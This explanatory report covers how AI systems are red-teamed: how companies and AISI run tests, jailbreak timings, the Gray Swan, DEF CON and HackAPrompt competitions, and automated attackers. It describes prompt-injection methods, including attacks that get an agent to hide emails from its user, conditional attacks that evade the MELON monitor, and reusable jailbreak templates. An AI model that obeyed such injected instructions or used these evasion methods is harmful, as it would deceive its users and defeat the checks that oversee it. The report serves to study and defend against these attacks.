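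Microsoft's team starts from the possible damage and works backwards to how someone could cause it. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this is more likely to find problems that matter in the real world than starting from a list of attack techniques. The same language model might help a novelist in one product and summarise patients' records in another, where a failure would do far more harm. The team also skips attacks that require abilities the model lacks. A small model may be unable to read base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, so testers would waste time hiding a harmful request in it. A larger model might decode the request and comply.

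### What testers can see and switch off

The results depend heavily on which version of the system the testers receive. Early in development, OpenAI may give them a model without safety measures, which helps the company learn what the model can do and look for unfamiliar risks. But such a model is awkward to use and behaves differently from the finished product. A later version with refusal training and filters is more realistic, but may lack the account bans and other enforcement that begin at launch. Testers can examine all the safeguards together only after release, when the public is already using the product.

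Suppose a tester gets an early model to explain how to grow a dangerous microbe, and a filter added a month later blocks the answer. The finding no longer reflects the product's safety well, but it shows the developer how much that safety depends on the filter.

Testers sometimes see more of the safeguards than any customer could. In June 2026, four private red-teaming organisations began testing GPT-5.6. According to the system card, a safety report OpenAI published with the model, they could see in real time how the classifiers labelled their messages. They could also read the reasoning of the monitor, a separate model that decides whether to block an answer. An expert with this access can tell which layer stopped an attack and change only the part that triggered it, so the time they need is a poor estimate of how long an outsider would take.

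### From the brief to a repeatable test

Before testing starts, the organisers write a brief. In OpenAI's exercises, it may describe the model, its known limitations and existing safeguards, the most important risks, and how to report findings. When the company wants to discover unfamiliar risks, it often keeps the brief open-ended so that testers can explore. For a more structured test, it specifies the subjects and the kinds of attacker in advance.

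The tools also affect how experts test. A chat window encourages them to explore, while an API lets them send prompts from a program. OpenAI has built a platform that shows several answers side by side, with set questions for the tester to answer.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple techniques often work at least as well as mathematically optimised attacks, and that the most effective attacks often combine weaknesses in several parts of a product. In one operation, the team first used prompts in languages with little training data to identify a product's internal functions. An indirect prompt injection then made the system write a script that ran those functions, and the team executed the script and extracted private user data. The testers wrote all the injections by hand. A test of the model alone would probably have missed the problem, because the damage depended on what the surrounding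 software allowed.

Open-ended testing can also expose failures that nobody had thought to look for. During red-teaming of GPT-4o's speech feature, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice in its replies.

OpenAI asks testers to record each finding, usually in a set format. A typical record includes the exact prompt and response or the whole conversation, the type of harm, and a severity rating and the reasons for it. Someone then has to decide which findings are urgent. For GPT-5.6, the private testers' attacks first had to produce prohibited answers on several examples. OpenAI then tried the successful attacks on longer hacking tasks, because it gave the highest priority to jailbreaks that would let an agent complete a whole operation.

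After testers find a problem, the developer fixes it and ideally creates a test that anyone on the staff can repeat. DALL-E's testers got sexual images past its defences with "visual synonyms", innocent descriptions of things that look like the forbidden content. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. A developer can store prompts like these, add variations and run them on every later version to check whether a change to the model has made the same problem possible again.

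OpenAI retested old jailbreaks before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its system card reports no material regressions, and the earlier hacking jailbreaks no longer produced a qualifying exploit on the company's benchmark. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeatable tests make such comparisons possible, but like benchmarks, they mostly cover what is already known.

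### How long experts take to defeat safeguards

Reports are often vague about how many problems experts find. OpenAI reports that it fixed everything the four private teams found in GPT-5.6 before launch, but doesn't say how many problems there were. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reports "dozens of vulnerabilities", including new routes to universal jailbreaks, from its biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025.

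AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart, both tested with their safeguards on. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak that got the first system to help with biological misuse, and more than seven hours to find one for the second. AISI links the improvement to protections that several companies had added, including further safety training and monitors that check conversations as they happen.

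The roughly fortyfold increase probably overstates how much harder it became to invent an attack. The expert beat the first system with a public jailbreak, so the 10 minutes excludes the time someone else spent devising it. Against the second system, the expert had to develop a new one. But real attackers can also use public jailbreaks, so forcing them to invent their own is still an improvement.

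For this comparison, AISI counted an attack as successful if the system complied with a high proportion of requests it was trained to refuse. The measure didn't cover whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could follow them. AISI does say that its universal jailbreaks reliably extract information about as accurate as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. It had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by then.

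Safeguards can be much stronger for some requests than for others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from half an hour to five hours. The search costs in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* varied even more between companies, by over a hundredfold. Davies attributes most of the improvement in jailbreak resistance to companies' investment in particular safeguards, because greater capability alone hasn't made models much harder to jailbreak.

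The public figures from 2026 come from OpenAI and mostly concern hacking. In its April system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that AISI found a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including agent tasks with several steps. GPT-5.5's safeguards included refusal training, a classifier that identified conversations about cybersecurity, and a monitor that blocked high-risk answers. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration error, so AISI couldn't check whether the final setup stopped the attack.

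GPT-5.6, released in July, had a further safeguard in its larger versions, classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of a harmful answer. AISI tested the system in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Its testers had access to the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

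OpenAI's account of Astra's jailbreak testing includes no AISI result and no figure for the hours experts spent. Four private organisations tested the model and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Those criteria had changed since GPT-5.6. An attack now had to get past OpenAI's policies, and the company also checked whether the model could still do the hacking task well. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company then acted to block them. The private teams' result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Astra had no jailbreaks.

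The seven-hour result concerns biology and the six-hour one hacking, so the figures don't form a single trend or show that safeguards became weaker. The times also depend on the testers' skill, how much of the safeguards they can see and which attacks they already know. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts, and Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". The figures do show that, in mid-2026, skilled testers could still defeat some of the best-defended systems in a few hours.

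### How the brief changes the result

Testers can get different results from the same system because their instructions differ. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. One set of instructions was simply to make the AI behave badly, while others were hundreds of words long and included rules, worked examples and definitions of each harm.

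To measure the effect, the researchers took five real briefs for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and AISI. They had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the next named loss of life, and the most specific also asked for instructions for making a particular poison.

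This produced 45 briefs. A small open-weight model wrote 100 attacks from each, and an automated method refined them. The researchers sent the attacks to five open-weight models, making 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 produced usable results. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

| Feature of the brief | Share of attempts judged successful |
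|---|---|
| Broad harm / narrower type / one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The average success rate varied little with the brief's level of detail, but it varied more for particular models and types of harm. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, 13.9% of attempts succeeded when the brief asked for physical harm in general, but only 5.3% when it named the poison. The researchers think that naming a notorious danger triggered refusals. For psychological harm, the most specific brief worked best, with 22.7% of attempts succeeding across the five models.

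A broad brief also lets the attacker choose easier requests. A higher success rate may therefore reflect many mild failures rather than more serious ones, and the study's headline rates counted both equally. An organisation worried about a particular poison still has to test the model with requests about that poison.

The researchers estimate that switching to another kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for switching to another target model. Increases of that size would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21% respectively. The kind of harm organisers ask testers to look for can therefore matter nearly as much as which of these models they test. But all the factors in the analysis together explained only about a tenth of the variation in results.

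The evidence is stronger for the effects of the harm and the level of detail than for those of the examples and definitions. The researchers chose the harm and the level of detail themselves, so they could compare otherwise similar briefs. The examples and definitions came with the original five briefs, so the difference between 21.7% and 14.4% may reflect something else about the briefs that contained examples. The main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a stronger commercial model as the attacker and when they attacked that model.

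No people took part as attackers. The effect on human testers could be smaller, because an expert might ignore a clumsy instruction or ask the organisers what it meant, or larger, if experts trust the brief and stop looking elsewhere. Feffer and colleagues present the simulations as a reason to run studies with people, which could give similar groups of experts different briefs for the same system.

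### Who decides what gets tested and fixed

At OpenAI, internal teams generally set the first priorities for testing because they know how the model was developed and have seen the early results. Outside experts can then add to the list. Ahmad and colleagues say that internal testers may have to do the testing themselves when legal restrictions or trade secrets make outside testing impractical, which can leave the most sensitive material with the least independent testing.

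Outsiders may also depend on the company for their definition of a failure. AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on all the hacking requests that OpenAI supplied, so the result covers only the dangers OpenAI thought to include. The private organisations that test OpenAI's models have worked with it through several launches. They already know its policies and safeguards, but this familiarity could also lead them to miss the same problems OpenAI does.

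At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams have the resources to fix them. This lets the red team concentrate on attacks, but it can't repair what it finds. Suppose it discovers that an email assistant leaks private messages, and the only quick fix is to remove a popular feature. The people who decide whether to remove it may also be responsible for releasing the product on time. A company can manage this conflict more easily if it decides before the exercise which findings would delay a release and who can order the delay.

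### Are these exercises for show?

Some critics suspect that red-teaming is "security theatre", a visible precaution that makes people feel safer without protecting them much. Feffer's 2024 review gave this suspicion some support, because none of the six exercises it compared stopped a release. OpenAI likewise released GPT-5.6 even though AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing and expected more.

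A working jailbreak still proves that a weakness exists, whatever the company's motives for looking. The developer can reproduce the jailbreak, fix the weakness and check that the fix works. The repairs to DALL-E and GPT-5.6 were useful even though both products went on sale. Requiring an exercise to stop a release is also a demanding test of whether it mattered, because a company can delay a product or restrict access to it instead. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, although it did so because of the model's hacking ability rather than a particular jailbreak.

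Finding a weakness doesn't show how many others there are. A jailbreak that an expert finds after six hours might be one of three or one of thousands, and fixing it doesn't show which. A test that finds nothing is even harder to interpret, because the testers may have had too little time or poor instructions. The criticism that red-teaming is theatre is therefore most convincing when a company presents an exercise as proof that its system is safe.

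Better reporting would let outsiders judge how much weight to give a result. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that developers might disclose which version was tested and when, what subjects the tests covered, who the testers were and some examples that influenced decisions. Feffer and colleagues want the instructions published too or, if the full text would help attackers, at least a description of their main features. Readers also need to know which safeguards were on, what the testers could see, how many hours they worked (including hours that produced nothing) and what counted as a success.

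An informative report might state that six biologists spent 200 hours testing the 3 June version of a chatbot, with all filters on and the classifiers' decisions visible. It would give the testers' instructions, list the four distinct problems they found with the severity of each, and add that an outside team retested the repairs and found that one failed. Prompts too dangerous to publish could go to an independent evaluator, who could check whether the jailbreaks worked and whether the repaired system blocked them.

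## Public competitions and bounties

In a public competition, hundreds or thousands of people attack the same AI systems for prizes. The organisers usually choose the harmful goals in advance, so participants have less freedom than an expert who can look for any problem, but they do decide which systems to attack and how long to keep trying. A bounty pays for each accepted finding, and many competitions pay bounties as well as prizes for the top places.

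### How a competition runs

The security company Gray Swan ran one of the largest competitions on its online platform in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, and over 60,000 attempts succeeded (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*). In each of the 44 scenarios, the agent had simulated tools and rules to follow, and participants tried to make it cause a specified harmful result. In one, a shopping assistant had information showing that its user was 14, and participants had to make it buy a gun.

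In Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, participants chose a scenario and an anonymised model, then wrote an attack. An automated judge gave an immediate verdict, which participants could appeal to experts from AISI or its US counterpart. The rules banned automated tools and required participants to keep their attacks secret until 30 days after the event. Secrecy limits copying, but many people can then spend time finding the same weakness separately.

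*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a competition in which participants eventually got every model to break every rule they targeted. About 3.4% of all attempts succeeded, but the paper reports an overall attack success rate of 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions, which can each contain several attempts. By that measure, the success rate was 27.1% for instructions hidden in material that the agent read and 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat.

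### What the prizes reward

About half of the competition's $171,800 in prize money went to the people with the most successes. Each participant could score once for each combination of the 44 scenarios and 22 models, or at most 968 times. Participants therefore had no reason to beat the same agent in the same scenario twice, even by exploiting a different weakness, but reusing an old attack on another model counted as much as inventing a new one. Gray Swan set a stricter rule for a smaller prize, which rewarded finding cases where an agent refused a harmless request. Those entries had to be meaningfully different from one another, even across models.

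The competition also used speed to break ties, and the first person to beat a given model in every scenario of a weekly batch won $300. Anyone racing for that prize would do best to try familiar attacks first. A contest run by Microsoft broke ties the same way, but it gave more points for harder levels, which makes it worthwhile to keep working on a difficult defence.

Some contests reward short attacks. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) includes an account by one team that built a tool to count the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its prompts, then trimmed prompts that already worked. On one level of the contest, the team's prompt had 42 tokens and the leaders' had 20, which made a difference of 264 points in scores of nearly 120,000. Such trimming could decide the ranking between teams that had solved the same levels.

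The contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) scored each successful attack as 5,000 minus the number of tokens. It also paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, and anyone who found a shorter one could take over the prize. The organisers wanted people to keep improving their attacks after someone had solved a challenge. But under this formula, a trimmed copy of a known attack beats a longer attack that exposes a different weakness. One competitor told Gray Swan that jailbreaks are much easier with a very long prompt, and described a 4,225-word prompt that Claude had written, which would probably have scored below zero in this contest.

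### Paying for statistical proof at DEF CON

The 2024 DEF CON exercise was a bounty on OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the filter that guarded it. In two days, 495 people prepared 200 reports (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*). The institute's staff and outside researchers judged the reports and paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

The panel judged whether each reported flaw was important, supported by the evidence and inconsistent with the model card. Most reports were sent back at the first check, commonly because they gave only one example of a known type of failure. A single bad answer can't disprove a statistical claim. If the claim is that a model refuses at least 95% of toxic questions of some kind, 20 typical questions should produce about one failure. Five or more failures would happen by chance in only about 1 in 400 such tests,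 so that result would be good evidence that the claim is false.

Many participants had come to break filters and found this standard frustrating. During the first day, the panel added a $50 prize for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for systematic flaws. So many single jailbreaks arrived that the panel stopped paying $50 for them by the end of the day. One security engineer objected to both the original standard and the later change, but went on to win two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus. McGregor and colleagues think the engineer would have given up without the early $50 payments.

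The winner of the best single submission prize describes a similar change of approach in an article for CSET. They earned their first bounty with a jailbreak that switched between languages. On the second day, the organisers required submissions in English because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. This made the judging more reliable but excluded the kind of weakness the winner had just demonstrated.

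The participant then looked for claims in the model card that could mislead users, and asked OLMo for legal help with laws that didn't exist, which OLMo confidently summarised. The panel wanted 20 different prompts instead of the original eight. The institute added a warning about professional advice to the model card in response to the finished report. Users could trigger the winning flaw without disguising their requests, so a contest that rewarded only jailbreaks would probably have missed it.

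While reading the reports, the panel also found that the filter was more permissive than expected. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to try again and refuse, instead of blocking the answer. Many of the reports directly or indirectly reflected this one design choice.

### The 139 findings from an unpublished exercise

In October 2024 the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and a US government partner held a red-teaming exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), 457 people enrolled in an online qualifier run with the US standards agency NIST, and the organisers drew the red-teamers from the 30 best performers. Two teams attacked products from four companies and assessed whether NIST's list of AI risks was useful for red-teaming.

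According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around AI systems' safeguards. For example, Meta's Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati, a finding that an English-only rule would have excluded. The researchers also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to use.

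The full report never appeared. Several people told Wired that officials withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, and NIST declined to comment. A participant confirms in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the report documented the weaknesses and the attacks used. Without the report, outsiders can't check how the organisers decided a method was new, or whether they counted the same trick used in four languages as one finding or four.

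### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, first held over three weeks in late 2025 with $40,000 in prizes, tested whether attackers could hijack an agent without its user noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 464 participants and 13 models. In 18 of the 41 scenarios the agent used tools such as email or online shopping, in 15 it wrote software, and in 8 it operated a computer through its screen.

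In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant wrote part of a fake marketing email that had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. Participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers also had vendors' filters switched off. The results therefore apply to models under conditions that favour the attacker, not to finished products.

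Two judges assessed most attacks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, for example by comparing its commands with the expected ones. A language model then scored the agent's final response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, including whether the response concealed the attack. The organisers set the pass mark at 7 based on earlier competitions and didn't tune it on this one. Thirty-two scenarios used both judges, seven used only the program and two used only the language model.

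Requiring concealment lowered the success rates considerably. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the program detected the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the language model's concealment check, which gives the reported success rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of the detected actions passed that check, so its reported 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate is 17 times as high as Opus's when attacks must stay hidden, but only about 8 times as high when every harmful action counts. Hidden attacks are more dangerous because the user can't respond to them, but an attack that the agent discloses can still do harm, such as leaking a private file.

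The other 11 models had success rates between these two. Agents using tools were the most vulnerable, with 4.82% of attempts succeeding, compared with 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. Opus 4.5 looks less safe when counting scenarios instead of attempts, because at least one attack succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 main scenarios. At least one succeeded against Gemini in all 37. The organisers left four pilot scenarios out of the reported rates.

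Participants saw the agent's response to each attempt before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The published rates are based on attempts, so unsubmitted attempts count as failures.

These totals exclude exact duplicates, meaning attacks with the same text that targeted the same model in the same scenario. The organisers found them by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from each attack's text. Changing a single character changes the hash, so near-copies stayed in the data.

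### Which attacks work on other models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each pairing of model and scenario, and reran them on the original model and the others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Almost none of the 276 that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a more vulnerable model, worked on Opus 4.5. The researchers suggest that attacks strong enough to work on a well-defended model exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks work only on weaker models.

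Part of the difference may arise because the attacks that beat Opus came from the minority of scenarios in which anyone could beat it, and those scenarios may have been easier on every model. Participants could also adapt an attack from one model to another during the contest, which would make transfer look more common than it is among independently invented attacks. A single run is also weak evidence of whether an attack transfers, because an attack sometimes failed when the researchers repeated it on the model it had originally beaten.

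Even so, attacks that beat the strongest models are good tests for other developers' models. But a developer with a strong model learns little from collecting attacks that worked on weak ones.

### Why a steady yield can hide repetition

The number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, describes this as showing "no sign of a plateau". That is true of successes, and it means participants didn't run out of attacks that worked. It doesn't show that they kept finding new problems at the same rate. In an invented competition where 3% of attempts always succeed, the totals could look like this:

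| Attempts so far | Successes so far | Distinct problems so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 6 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 8 |
| 3,000 | 90 | 9 |
| 4,000 | 120 | 9 |

After the first 1,000 attempts, the rate of success stays steady, but most successes repeat weaknesses that someone has already found, so new weaknesses are discovered more slowly.

The arena data contain repetition of this kind. Dziemian and colleagues searched for groups of successful attacks with nearly identical wording. The largest group had 63 attacks, all from one participant and all presenting the agent's task as a simulation with a fake control panel. With small changes, this template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An analyst might reasonably count these 63 attacks as one problem. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 also rose more steeply at about the time participants discovered widely reusable templates,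 so one discovery can lead to more successes for a long time afterwards.

The five groups the researchers found contain only 117 attacks, so near-copies don't account for most of the successes. But two attacks can exploit the same weakness in different words. The researchers also sorted the attempts into 27 overlapping strategies, and an average attempt used four of them. These are ways of attacking rather than weaknesses, so 27 isn't the number of distinct problems either. Nobody has published that number for the arena, and anyone estimating how many problems remain unfound would need it.

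### The 2026 rounds and bounties on finished products

Gray Swan now repeats the arena with new scenarios and models. *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists five more rounds between the start of 2026 and August. Repeating the contest matters because fixed tests quickly become less useful. Reflection planted the same standard injection in each of 1,509 agent tasks, and the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never carried it out. A human attacker would have changed the wording after the first few failures. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, recommends competitions for this reason.

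Newer models resist injection better on other tests too. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports benchmark results in which attackers beat Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. They beat GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15. If every attempt had an independent 3.1% chance, 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time. The lower observed rate of 20.0% suggests that some cases were much easier than others.

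Bounties on finished products test the safeguards that the arena left out. Reflection is co-sponsoring a three-week bounty for injections against production agents, including the software that runs the model and its tools. In October 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a $300,000 challenge, compared with a $171,800 prize pool for the 2025 competition. Reflection also bought 1,500 hours of red-teaming from two outside firms. Buying hours lets a company see how much effort produced no findings. A company that pays only for accepted findings would also need to record participants' time to know this.

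Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. At the 0.5% rate that the arena recorded for Opus 4.5, about 30 would have. The assistant had a newer model and explicit instructions never to reveal secrets because of an email, which may explain the difference. The attackers also made far fewer attempts each than those in the large competitions:

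| Exercise | Participants | Attempts | Attempts per participant | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent competition, 2025 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | about 900 | over 62,000 |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | 585 | 8,648 |
| Email assistant challenge, 2026 | about 2,000 | 6,000 | 3 | 0 |

### Who takes part and how hard they try

Entrants to these contests are self-selected, and many drop out early. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) studied a ten-day contest with 11 challenges. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one challenge, and the researchers call them active players. About 98% of active players solved the introductory challenge, compared with 42% of all registrants. The 98% figure makes the challenge look almost trivial, partly because it excludes anyone who tried but never solved a challenge.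 The same effect appears in the last challenge, which 34% of active players and 15% of registrants solved.

The results depend on participants' interests as well as their skill. At DEF CON most participants targeted the filter, as one might expect of hackers, although they could have tested many other claims in OLMo's model card. A small number of reports about legal advice or factual errors is therefore weak evidence of how common those problems are.

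Even among people who stay, effort is very uneven. In the arena, the 50 participants who made the most attempts accounted for about 88% of all attempts. The top 50 by submissions and the top 50 by successes had similar shares of those totals. The 50 most active participants averaged about 4,800 attempts, and the other 414 averaged about 80. Dziemian and colleagues say that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence. But if the same people led on all three counts, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else, so persistence explains their lead better than skill does.

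This concentration makes the results less certain than the number of attempts suggests. The researchers give the 4.82% rate for tool-using agents a margin of error of ±0.14 percentage points. That is about right for tens of thousands of independent attempts, but one person's thousands of attempts, often variations on a favourite template, are not independent. Without a few of the busiest participants, the rate could have differed by much more than 0.14 points.

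The ranking of models is more reliable than the attack success rates themselves. The organisers hid the models' names and listed them in a different order for each participant, and most models faced 130 to 160 attackers. Models with more attackers didn't have clearly higher attack success rates. But models with similar numbers of attackers may still have faced different numbers of attempts, because one persistent person can make more attempts than dozens of casual ones.

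If competitions published anonymous results for each participant, others could measure how much the success rate depends on whether it is averaged over attempts or over participants. Suppose one person makes 4,000 attempts and succeeds 40 times, while nine others make 100 attempts each and succeed 10 times each. The success rate over all attempts is 2.7%, but the average participant's rate is 9.1%. The first figure mostly reflects one person's attacks, while the second gives a casual entrant the same weight as someone who spent three weeks on the problem.

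## Automated attack generation

The 50 most active participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena made about 4,800 attempts each. A program can make that many with little supervision. Developers use automated attackers to find weaknesses and to produce examples for training the next model to resist attacks.

### The attack loop

*The Attacker Moves Second* describes most automated attacks as a loop of four steps: propose, score, select and update. Suppose the goal is to make an email assistant forward a private file. An attack program proposes several versions of a hidden instruction and runs the assistant on each. A scorer rates how close each version came to the goal. The program keeps the most promising versions, uses them to write new ones, and repeats the loop until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

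A scorer that reports only success or failure is little help early in a search, when every attempt fails and near misses score the same as hopeless attempts. Many attackers therefore use finer scores, such as another model's rating from 1 to 10 or the probability that the target model assigns to the forbidden reply.

The main families of attack differ in how they propose candidates. Gradient methods use the numbers into which a language model converts text before processing it. Someone with a copy of the model can calculate how changing those numbers would change the probability of a harmful reply, then use the result to choose which tokens to swap. But the calculation usually produces numbers that match no real token, and the gain can vanish when the program substitutes the nearest real one. GCG, the attack that adds a string of characters to each request, tests 512 candidates at each of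 500 steps to build a string of only 20 tokens. *The Attacker Moves Second* found such methods unreliable and used them against only one of the 12 defences it tested.

Search methods need only the target's replies. In the same study, a language model received a sample of earlier attacks with their scores and wrote eight new candidates at a time. The program could query the target up to 800 times per scenario, though most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

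Reinforcement learning goes further and trains a model to write attacks. A common version, called GRPO, has the attacker make several attempts at the same goal and compares each attempt's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, and a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, which is another reason to give partial credit.

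Training an attacker model takes a lot of compute, but the trained model writes attacks quickly. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, report that trained attackers running on local hardware took 0.03 to 0.21 seconds to write an attack, compared with 2.6 to 3.6 seconds for methods that repeatedly query a hosted model during each attack.

| Family | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
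| Gradient | The model's weights | 256,000 candidates tested for one GCG string |
| Search | Replies, and ideally a filter's scores | Up to hundreds of queries for every new goal |
| Reinforcement learning | Replies, and sometimes word probabilities | A long training run, then very little per attack |

### Twelve defences that failed

*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work and adapted it. The adapted attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

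Some of the defences changed the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Others put a filter around the model, retrained it on examples of attacks, or planted a secret test that an injection would disturb. A fixed set of attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against one retrained model, MetaSecAlign, and the adaptive search raised this to 96%. Against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, attacks found by reinforcement learning achieved every goal.

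The researchers also ran a standard fixed injection and their adaptive search on the same models, with and without defences. The rates below are the shares of scenarios in which each attack succeeded. The adaptive search could use up to 800 queries.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
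| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (secret second run) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed injection never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, but a better attack succeeded against the undefended model in three quarters of the scenarios. Anyone who tested a new defence on that model with the fixed injection would have measured an attack success rate of zero and might have credited the defence.

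Fixed test sets were also misleading because they consist of attacks that worked on earlier models, and some developers had trained their defences on similar examples. A good score could therefore mean only that the defence detected familiar wording. When researchers did try automated attacks, they often ran a general-purpose one on a small budget and didn't adapt it to the defence.

The MELON defense runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and attributes the agent's actions to an injection if the agent repeats them. An attack can pass this check by applying only when the agent is doing the original task. With Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, the automated search reached 76% of its goals without information about how MELON worked. When the attacker had the published description, the search reached 95% and quickly found conditional attacks of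 this kind.

The attackers had favourable conditions, such as access to the filters' confidence scores, and the study tested whether each defence could be broken with any amount of effort. Even so, the effort was usually small in the successful scenarios, where the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence.

Two of the defences, Spotlighting and PIGuard, seem to have helped GPT-5 Mini somewhat, although results varied a lot between runs of the search. But Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard on, compared with 74% without it. The researchers left out defences that make an agent settle its plan before it reads any outside material, because these would have blocked the attacks by design in most of the chosen scenarios. Such defences suit only a limited set of tasks.

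### Success without variety

Rewarding an attacker model only for success gives it no incentive to find a second trick once one works. Under GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the hundredth use of a trick can receive as much reward as the first, so the attacker may end up producing little else. Researchers call this mode collapse. It matters most when a developer uses the attacks to train a model, because thousands of versions of one trick may teach the model to resist only that trick.

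*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attackers and found that training a model on the more successful one's attacks protected it less against new kinds of attack. During training, 68.75% of attacks by a method called PISmith succeeded against a small open-weight model, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each method's successful attacks and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had seen. The strongest of these succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's. He and colleagues attribute the gap partly to a lack of variety in PISmith's attacks, though other differences between the two methods may also contribute.

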